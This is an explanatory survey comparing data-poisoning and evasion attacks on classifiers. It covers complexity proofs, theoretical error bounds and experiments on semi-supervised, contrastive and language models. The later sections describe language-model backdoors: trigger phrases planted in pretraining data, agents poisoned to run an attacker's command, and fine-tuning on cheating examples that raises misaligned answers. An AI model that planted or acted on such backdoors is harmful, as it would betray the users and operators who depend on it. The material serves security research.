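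Suppose the classifier has four weights and no constant term. The weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) fit all six training examples and give the target a score of 3, so a clean model can classify it as positive. To make the target negative, the attacker needs $w_4 < 0$. The edge $v_1v_2$ has the score $w_1 + w_2 + w_4$, which must be positive. If the attacker has changed neither vertex's label, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are also negative, and the sum cannot be positive. The attacker must therefore change the label of at least one end of every edge, so the changed vertices form a vertex cover. Changing an edge's own label never reduces the number of changes, because the attacker could change one of its ends instead.

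Conversely, any cover gives a working attack. If the attacker changes the labels of $v_1$ and $v_2$, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fit everything: the two changed vertices score 3, $v_3$ scores −1, the edges score 5, 1 and 1, and the target scores −1. So the smallest number of label changes that works is the size of the smallest cover, which is two for the triangle. The same construction works for any graph.

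As printed, the proof holds only for classifiers without a constant term. A classifier with all four weights at 9 and a constant of −10 gives the vertices and the target a score of −1 and the edges a score of 17, so the attacker would not have to change anything. Adding three copies of an all-zero example labelled positive to the training set fixes this. The attacker would have to change all three to allow a negative constant, which is more changes than covering the triangle requires. The constant is then zero or more, and the rest of the proof works as before. A larger graph needs as many copies as it has vertices.

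### Few changes on real data, but an unreliable victim

NP-completeness concerns finding the smallest set of label changes in the worst case, but attackers rarely need the smallest set or a method that works in every case. Gupta and colleagues find a workable set with ordinary training. They add many copies of the target with the wrong label, train a linear classifier on the enlarged data, and then change the label of every original example that this classifier gets wrong. On 15 datasets, this took less than two minutes per target on average. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels out of about 1,400 was enough for some linear classifier to misclassify it as a 4.

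However, the victim may not learn that classifier. Gupta and colleagues also retrained models on the changed labels and recorded how often these models assigned the target to the desired class. The table gives averages over targets for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Printed letters, D or O | 2.9% | 55% |
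| Census records, by income | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing images, pullover or shirt | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets | 23.6% | 100% |
| Loan applications | 31.7% | 93% |

On datasets where changing a few labels was enough for a suitable classifier to exist, retraining usually failed to produce it or did so only about half the time. The attack was reliable only on datasets where it changed more than a tenth of the labels. These counts are upper limits, and the true minimum may be much lower. On a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, an earlier method that uses the victim's loss function changed 67 labels on average and succeeded 61% of the time, while the method of Gupta and colleagues changed 1,758 and succeeded 99% of the time. Their lower limits do not show how close these counts are to the minimum, because they average less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets.

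The theorem also leaves out clean-label attacks, because its attacker changes labels and nothing else.

### Exact attacks on neural networks

Evasion loses some of its computational advantage when the model is a neural network with ReLU units, because finding the exact smallest change that evades the model is also NP-hard. Most networks use these units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit can be on or off, so an exact method may have to consider a vast number of combinations.

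*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) shows how much larger the exact optimisation problem is for poisoning than for evasion. It combines the changes to the training data, every training step and the final prediction into a single problem, which a solver can in principle solve exactly. For evasion, the weights are known, and each unit needs one on-or-off variable. For poisoning, the weights are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, and each unit needs a separate variable for every example in every training step. A network with 100 hidden units would need 100 of these variables for evasion, but 5 million for poisoning if it were trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 50 examples. Sosnin and colleagues obtained exact answers only for small linear models, and only with the starting weights and the order of the data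 fixed in advance.

Even so, complexity theory does not put the two problems in different classes. If the starting weights and data order are fixed, an attacker can check a proposed set of poisons by training the model once. This check takes polynomial time, so exact poisoning is at most polynomially harder than an NP-complete problem such as exact evasion. In practice, both attackers use gradients and accept an approximate answer, so the differences in computing time described earlier matter more than these worst cases.

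### How much error can a poisoner force?

Other theorems ignore computing time and ask how much damage a given number of poisons can do. They treat targeted poisoning as a game with two classes:

1. Nature draws $n$ training examples and one target from the same distribution.
2. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's true label, and replaces up to a share $\eta$ of the training examples with anything at all.
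3. The learner trains on the result without knowing which input is the target, and then classifies it.

The attacker wins if the learner gets the target wrong. The learner can use any training method, so the results describe the best possible defence, not how an ordinary victim behaves.

Whether targeted poisoning is harder in principle depends on how flexible the learner's set of classifiers is. This flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that label every point on a line to the right of some threshold "ship" and everything else "frog" have $d = 1$, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left of two points "ship" and the right one "frog". Linear classifiers with $p$ features and a constant term have $d = p + 1$.

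Suppose first that some classifier in the set makes no errors on clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lowest error the learner can guarantee is then of order $d\eta$. With $d = 10$, poisoning 0.1% of the data would therefore put about 1% of targets at risk, up to a constant factor.

A simple attack shows why the error grows with $d$. Suppose there are 11 inputs that the classifiers can label in any combination. One makes up 95% of the data and the other ten make up 0.5% each. Among 10,000 training examples, each rare input appears about 50 times. An attacker with a budget of 1% can replace 100 examples, so if the target is one of the rare inputs, they replace every copy of it with the common input. The training data then contains no information about the target's label, and the learner can only guess. Rare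 inputs make up 5% of targets, so the error rises from almost zero to about 2.5%. With twice as many rare inputs of the same frequency, it would be 5%. An attacker who can only make small changes to images of the poison class cannot erase evidence in this way.

The matching defence divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. With 50,000 examples and 50 poisons, the method of Hanneke and colleagues uses 350 groups of about 143 examples. The poisons can spoil at most 50 of the 350 models, so the attack succeeds only if about 125 of the unpoisoned models also misclassify the target. If models trained on 143 examples are fairly accurate, that can happen for only a small share of targets. The vote also gives a guarantee for each prediction. If 300 models vote "frog" and 50 vote "ship", replacing up to 124 training examples cannot change the outcome.

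For the networks in earlier sections, these limits are too weak to be useful. The new linear layer that Shafahi and colleagues attacked had 2,048 features, so $d$ was 2,049. One poison among 1,801 examples gives $d\eta \approx 1.1$, and an error limit above 100% offers no protection. The theorem is compatible with their perfect success rate but does not explain it.

### Guessing a poisoned coin

Poisoning can do more damage if even the best classifier makes some errors. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best classifier on clean data, is then of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d\eta$ is 0.0001, the error is of order 0.01% when a perfect classifier exists, while the excess error is of order 1% when none does.

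Their argument starts from a coin-tossing game. The learner sees $n$ tosses and has to predict one more, but the attacker has seen that target toss and can change a share $\eta$ of the others. If the coin is fair and there is no attack, every learner is wrong half the time. If there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker can change 1% of them, a learner that predicts the more common side is wrong about 98% of the time. This is because the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so the attacker can nearly always reverse the majority by changing 100 tosses.

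Hanneke and colleagues had shown that every deterministic learner, one that always gives the same answer for the same data, has a similar weakness. As the coin's bias changes from all tails to all heads, the learner must switch its prediction somewhere. At that bias, a few changes to almost any training set are enough to flip the prediction. The attacker can then force an error of at least twice the lowest possible, which is nearly 100% for a fair coin.

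A learner can largely avoid this by using randomness. If it picks 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and takes their majority, about one of them will be poisoned. One toss rarely decides the vote, so the learner's error is about 58% instead of 98%.

No learner can remove the excess completely. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that a learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. A good learner should nearly always predict tails at $p = 0.4$ and heads at $p = 0.6$, so $F$ rises from about 0 to about 1 between them. There are ten steps of width 0.02 between $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$, so $F$ must rise by about 0.1 or more on at least one of them.

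The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the target toss is heads, the attacker changes 1% of the tosses to tails, so that the data look as if they came from the lower end of the step. If the target is tails, the attacker makes the data look as if they came from the upper end. The learner is then less likely to predict heads when the target is heads than when it is tails. Its error is therefore at least 4 percentage points higher than that of the best prediction on clean data. For a general budget $\eta$, the range has width $2\sqrt\eta$ and each step has width $2\eta$, so there are $1/\sqrt\eta$ steps, and the steepest gives an excess error of order $\sqrt\eta$.

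With $d$ different coins, the attacker uses the whole budget on the target's coin. That coin accounts for about $n/d$ tosses, so the poisoned share of those is $d\eta$, and the excess becomes $\sqrt{d\eta}$. In the full proof, the coins' biases are also random, so that the learner cannot infer one coin's bias from the others.

To match this limit, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that chooses among $M$ classifiers at random, with probabilities

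$$\Pr[h] \propto e^{-t L_S(h)}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{\eta}}$$

where $L_S(h)$ is the share of training examples that classifier $h$ gets wrong. Accurate classifiers are more likely choices, but the attacker can change each $L_S(h)$ by at most $\eta$. With 100 classifiers and a budget of 0.01%, $t$ is about 215, and the attacker can change the probability of choosing any one classifier by only about 4%. If the set is infinite, the learner first picks a finite number of representatives.

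These results describe how the error grows but don't help much in estimating its size. The proven upper limit is $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\ln(e/(d\eta))$, which is below 100% only if $d\eta$ is less than about four in a million. The proven lower limit is $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The limits above are averages over targets, but some targets are much harder to poison than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each target. Let $n$ now be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the target correctly with some fixed high probability. The conjecture is that a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most about $N/n$ poisons, whatever the defence. If the target is a frog image that takes 100 clean examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate at most about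 500 poisons. If the image takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit falls to about 50.

The reasoning is that if more than one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned example. The rule also fits the result of Hanneke and colleagues. In the worst case, a learner needs on the order of $d$ clean examples, so the tolerable poisoned share is about $1/d$. At that share, $d\eta$ reaches 1 and their result no longer guarantees anything.

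Wang and colleagues verify the conjecture in three idealised settings. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together, as if it had a perfect feature extractor, and only has to match $k$ groups to $k$ labels. It needs about $k$ clean examples, and the attacker has to poison about $1/k$ of the training set, which is thousands of examples when $k$ is 10 and the training set has 50,000. In the hardest, $m$ inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. The attacker then has to poison about $1/m$ of the training set, or a single example if each input appears once. In the third, each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

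The coin game shows that the conjecture can be too pessimistic when labels are noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 tosses to identify the likelier side with 90% probability, so the conjecture predicts that the learner can tolerate about 244 poisons among a million tosses. But heads leads by about 20,000, so the attacker would have to change about 10,000 tosses to overturn the majority. The conjecture allows for a constant factor, but here the factor grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair.

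*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises two other difficulties. First, $n$ is usually unknown and hard to determine. Second, the conjecture lets the attacker delete examples, so it can overstate the danger from indiscriminate attackers who can only add them.

The conjecture still suggests a practical defence, because a learner that needs fewer clean examples can train more models on smaller groups of data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding data augmentation to a majority-vote defence. The defence could then provably withstand twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and three times as many on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, without losing accuracy.

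### Concentration of measure

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) derives both evasion and poisoning attacks from concentration of measure, the fact that when points have many independent coordinates, almost every point is close to any region that is not extremely small. For example, only about half of all sequences of 10,000 fair coin tosses have more tails than heads, but nearly all the others would if at most 150 tosses were changed.

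In general, suppose a region has probability $\varepsilon$ and points have $m$ independent coordinates. All but a share $\gamma$ of points can then reach the region by changing at most

$$b = \sqrt{m \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}}$$

coordinates. For a poisoner, each coordinate is a training example, and the region contains the training sets from which the learner would misclassify the target anyway. For an evader, each coordinate is one part of the input, and the region contains the inputs that the finished model misclassifies. The table applies the formula to both attacks.

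| | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 50,000 training examples | 3,072 input values |
| Chance of an error without an attack | 1% of training sets | 1% of inputs |
| Changes needed for 99% success | 679 (1.4%) | 168 (5.5%) |

The percentages in the last row show that both attacks exist under nearly the same condition, which is that the victim already makes occasional errors. They do not show that poisoning is easier, because the two budgets have no common unit. The poisoner does not need false labels, because the replacement examples are correctly labeled and could have occurred naturally. The poisoner can also aim for a particular wrong class, if $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the target receives that class without an attack.

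The attacker needs a smaller budget as $\varepsilon$ rises. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which the images that clean networks often misclassified were the easiest to poison. The majority-vote defence can work despite the theorem because voting makes $\varepsilon$ extremely small for most targets, so the attacker needs a larger budget.

The independence assumption suits poisoning better than evasion, because learning theory normally treats training examples as independent draws, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated in this way. But the poisoning theorem also assumes a strong attacker, who sees the whole training set before choosing what to replace and may swap an image for an entirely different one. The learner must also be deterministic, so the attacker can know exactly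 what it will learn from any data.

The 2018 proof shows only that suitable changes exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time, provided $\varepsilon$ is not vanishingly small. The poisoner goes through the training examples in order and, at each one, estimates the probability that the data will produce the desired error if the remaining examples are random. They replace the example if that would raise the probability by a set factor, or if keeping it would lower the probability by that factor.

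The attacker needs around 10,000 trials to estimate a probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value. A poisoner making one such estimate for each of 50,000 training examples would need 500 million training runs. An evader making one for each of 3,072 input values would need about 31 million passes through a trained model. Etesami and colleagues note that their evasion results do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

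No theorem could show that poisoning is harder than evasion for every learner, because a single mislabelled training example is enough to make the nearest-neighbour rule misclassify a target. A general result would have to specify the learner and the limits on both attackers. None of the theorems here covers the case Zhu and colleagues had in mind, in which an attacker slightly alters a few correctly labelled images and a deep network then trains on them by gradient descent. The evidence that poisoning is harder in that case comes from experiments and from the difficulty of predicting what the victim will learn.

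## When is poisoning as easy as evasion, or easier?

The 2019 comparison by Zhu and colleagues limits the poisoner much more than the evader. The poisoner may not use false labels, edit the target or query the victim model, while the evader may edit the target and attacks a model with no special defences. Relaxing the poisoner's limits or tightening the evader's can close or reverse the gap in difficulty.

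### False labels

If the attacker adds the mislabelled copy of the frog photograph described earlier, the victim minimises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + L\big(f(x_t;\theta), y_p\big)\right)$$

If an attacker can add the target frog to the training set with the label "ship", the victim's training loss includes the attacker's objective, the loss for classifying that frog as a ship. Training then minimises this loss directly. The attacker has to predict only that the model will fit its training data, while even a white-box evader has to search for a perturbation. In a clean-label attack, the victim's loss has no such term, so the attacker has to find ship images that have a similar effect on training.

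Deep networks usually fit mislabelled training data. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, notes that a network that can memorise its training set will learn a wrong label from a single mislabelled example. Much of the difficulty of targeted poisoning therefore comes from the clean-label rule. Retraining alone protects the target only if the victim's learning rule limits the influence of any single example, as averaging does but the nearest-neighbour rule does not.

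Carlini adds that mislabelled examples are easy to detect, since anyone who looks at the picture and its label can see the mistake. But this protects the victim only if someone looks, and many large training sets aren't checked this way.

### Captions from the web

A contrastive image-text model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learns from images with captions instead of images labeled from a fixed list of classes. One network maps an image $a$ to a vector $f(a)$, and another maps a caption $b$ to $g(b)$. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b)\rangle$ for an image and its caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify the frog photograph, a user compares its vector with those of "a photo of a frog", "a photo of a ship" and so on, and picks the caption whose vector is most similar.

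The caption works as a label, and whoever posts the picture writes the caption. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired each target image with captions describing a wrong class, chosen at random from 1,000. They trained models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images from the web. With three poisoned pairs per target, the models classified the target as the chosen class in 40% of trials. This attack poisoned one image in a million, compared with typically one in a hundred in the clean-label experiments on CIFAR-10.

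In a different collection of 15 million images, 15 poisons succeeded in 20% of trials. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, though the attack worked half as often as on the smaller one, with five times as many poisons.

They give two reasons why these models are so exposed. First, nobody reviews the captions. Labelling ImageNet by hand cost an estimated several million dollars, and avoiding such costs is a main reason to use uncurated data. Automated cleaning removes duplicates and obvious noise, but it isn't designed to stop an attacker. Second, the gap between performance on training data and on new data is larger for contrastive models than for ordinary classifiers, which suggests that contrastive models overfit more.

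A false caption is less reliable than a false label in one respect. Training can fit the poisoned pair by moving the frog's vector towards the caption's, but it can also move the caption's vector towards the frog's, which doesn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore used several different captions for each target, so that moving the one image vector is an easier way to fit the poisons than moving all the caption vectors.

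The attacker also doesn't need to know how people will use the model. Carlini and Terzis's attack succeeded in the same cases whether they classified images by comparing them with captions or by training a new linear layer on the image vectors, using 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures.

### Labels guessed by the model

In semi-supervised learning, the victim has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on the confident guesses as if a person had assigned them. An attacker who can only add unlabelled images can therefore still cause the model to label a frog "ship".

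Carlini added the target, an image of a frog, to the unlabelled training data, along with a series of blends between it and a labelled image of a ship, the class the attacker wanted the model to predict. The model first learns the labelled ship. It then gives the same label to the blend most like that ship, trains on this guess, and does the same with each successive blend until it labels the frog as a ship.

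A simplified model shows why the attack needs a minimum number of poisons. Suppose training extends a label to any image within 1 unit of one that already has it, and the frog is 10 units from the ship. With ten evenly spaced images, the last of which is the frog, every gap is 1 unit and the label reaches the frog. With nine, every gap is 1.11 units and the label doesn't spread at all. Carlini saw a similar effect in real training runs. When there were too few blends near the target, the label usually spread about 90% of the way and stopped.

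Carlini tested the attack on three datasets and three recent training methods. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images for CIFAR-10, succeeded in 67% of trials, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. The attacker in these tests knew at least one of the victim's labelled images. Without that knowledge, the attacker had to poison 1% of the data to succeed about half the time, although the model still misclassified the target in every trial.

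This training method makes poisoning easier because it learns by spreading labels to similar images. The attacker only has to provide a path for the label to follow, without calculating how the weights will change. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods, but rarely against four older ones whose accuracy was only about 60%. When Carlini deliberately weakened the recent methods, they also became harder to poison. More labelled data often helped the victim. With one method, the attack succeeded in five of eight trials when the victim had 40 labels, but in only one of eight when it had 4,000. With the most accurate method, it succeeded in seven of eight trials at both label counts.

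Here too, success depended on the choice of target and poison class. In a set of 1,600 shorter training runs, attacks succeeded about 85% of the time when the poison class was "bird" or "cat" and 25% when it was "horse". Carlini found no explanation for why some images were easier to attack. Carlini also developed a defence that monitors how predictions change during training, and it perfectly separated the poisons from the clean images in these experiments.

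The table compares these attacks with a clean-label attack on ordinary training, using the *SAGE* result from an earlier section. None of the attacks alters the target at test time.

| Victim's training | Source of the false label | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | None | 500 of 50,000 | 75% |
| Semi-supervised, CIFAR-10 | The model's own guesses | About 50 of 50,000 | 71% |
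| Contrastive, Conceptual Captions | Captions written by the attacker | 3 of 3 million | 40% |
| Contrastive, larger collection | Captions written by the attacker | 15 of 15 million | 20% |

### Why a trigger is easier to learn

In a backdoor attack, the poisons only have to make the model associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. They don't have to change its prediction for an unaltered frog photograph.

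Take a linear classifier with one extra feature, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let $w_T$ be the number of points the trigger adds to the lead of "ship" over "frog". The gradient of an example's loss with respect to $w_T$ is proportional to this feature, so it is zero for every clean example, and only the poisons change $w_T$.

Suppose the victim goes through the data once, in batches of $B$ examples with learning rate $\eta$. Each poison appears in one batch and changes $w_T$ by $\eta |g|/B$, where $g$ is its gradient for that weight. As long as the model has not yet fitted the poisons, $k$ of them change $w_T$ by about

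$$\Delta w_T \approx \frac{k\,\eta\,|g|}{B}$$

The number of clean examples does not appear in this formula. If each poison adds 0.02 points, then 100 poisons add 2 points and 250 add 5. A frog image with a lead of 3 points is therefore classified as a ship with 250 poisons but not with 100, whether the victim has a million clean examples or a billion.

A clean-label poisoner who leaves the frog unaltered has no such free weight to use. The frog shares its features with many clean frogs, and training on them moves the same weights back towards the right answer. In a real network, the trigger also shares some weights with ordinary inputs, so clean data can weaken a backdoor too, but usually less directly.

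Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, roughly the same as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the grading-script instruction rose to 16%, and the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

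Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. If the task and the trigger always occur together, training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger helps training link the behaviour to the trigger instead. They saw the effect in small models trained on specially constructed data, so it may not be common. Clean frog images don't give comparable help to a poisoner whose target is an unmodified frog.

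A trigger doesn't always make poisoning easier. Carlini and Terzis needed about 300 poisons to plant a backdoor that worked half the time in a model trained on 3 million images, 100 times as many as they used against a single target. To attack a single target with false captions, they only had to make the model memorise one picture, whereas a backdoor has to work on any picture that carries the patch. A trigger is most useful when the attacker can't put a mislabelled copy of the target in the training data, or doesn't yet know which input to attack.

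In the backdoor experiments, the amount of clean data again mattered little beyond a certain point. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about as strong whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, the backdoor began to weaken only when the training set exceeded a million images. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a network with 1 million weights, worked erratically with 5 million, and worked every time with 30 million.

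### Backdoors in language models

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected largely from the web. Anyone who writes a document in that training text therefore also writes its labels, so the clean-label rule has no clear equivalent for these models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

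When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the attack's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. In another test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

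These results do not refute Zhu and colleagues' claim about unmodified targets. The attack works only if the trigger is in the prompt, so the attacker needs some influence over the test input, as an evader does. The poisoned documents contain both the trigger and the response to it, which makes them more like mislabelled examples than clean-label poisons. Souly and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with each other and did not compare poisoning with evasion. But their finding counts against the assumption that poisoning must become harder as the training set grows.

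In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can survive post-training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models, using only clean data, to be agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

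They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text, file paths containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows, for the more effective of two poison designs, the share of requests for which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

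| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack would be less dependable in a single use than its 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts suggests. If the attempts are independent, the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. Hu and colleagues argue that many attempts are realistic, because an agent encounters the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs only one success.

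Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The attack still had some effect on the 4-billion-parameter model when only 0.0005% of tokens were poisoned. This was about 500,000 tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

The attack with the ordinary-text trigger comes closer to poisoning an unmodified target, because the attacker doesn't modify the request. It also worked for file paths that were not in the poisoned data. But it still relies on a recognisable feature that the target inputs share and most other inputs lack, and a particular frog photograph may have no such feature. The attack is therefore more like one on a group of inputs than one on a single ordinary member of a class.

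### When evasion becomes harder

A victim can prepare for evasion through adversarial training, which means training on the most damaging perturbations it can find:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training image, the victim searches for the perturbation within the cap $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. The evader still attacks a fixed boundary, but the victim has already moved that boundary away from many images.

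RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 test lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 steps and counts any wrong class as a success. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 models from this test. The most robust classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so the attacks fooled it on about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. An attacker who needed a specific wrong label, such as "ship", would succeed less often.

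In the *SAGE* experiments, gradient matching succeeded against networks with ordinary training in 75% of trials, with the same cap on pixel changes. Poisoning an undefended network can therefore work far more often than evading a well-defended one. To compare the attacks fairly, researchers would have to run both against the same adversarially trained network.

The 98 defended models had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unaltered images, they were an average of 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, which gives victims a reason not to use adversarial training.

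Further progress may be slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy on this test to about 90% at most. It estimates that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attacks alter some images so much that the original label no longer fits. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised defence, but under a different version of the attacks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

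Limits on queries also weaken black-box evasion. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that one established method needed an average of 401 queries against an undefended ImageNet network and succeeded 99.8% of the time. Defended models can require far more. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) allows up to a million queries in its test of an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that the success of several query-based attacks on text classifiers fell to nearly zero as the number of allowed queries dropped from 20 to 1. An evader can still build the attack on a substitute model without querying the target.

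The total number of queries may understate the difficulty of evasion. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that an evader searching for the boundary of a content filter submits many inputs that the filter flags as bad. The operator may then slow down or suspend the account. Their attacks trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer of these detections, though some need many more queries in total. Slowing down or suspending accounts does not affect a poisoner who sends no queries.

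An attacker who cannot alter the test input, like the retailer in the spam-filter example, cannot use evasion, so even an unreliable poisoning attack offers a better chance of success.

### One poisoned dataset, many victims

Zhu and colleagues also mention that an attacker who puts poisons on the web can compromise every model whose trainer collects them, an advantage that success rates for a single victim don't measure. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, attacks on networks trained from scratch succeeded 26% of the time on average. If each of ten victims had that chance of misclassifying the target, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would misclassify it would be 95%. The real chance is probably lower, because a target that resists poisoning in one network is likely to resist it in others.

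A single poisoned feature extractor can affect many classifiers. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attack on contrastive learning from unlabelled images. The poisoned images cause classifiers for several tasks, all built on the same extractor, to misclassify unmodified inputs the attacker has chosen.

An evader can reuse an edited photograph against several models too, but has to submit it to each one. A poisoner doesn't have to contact the victims or even know who they are. This helps an attacker who is content to fool any of them, but not one who needs a particular company's filter to fail.
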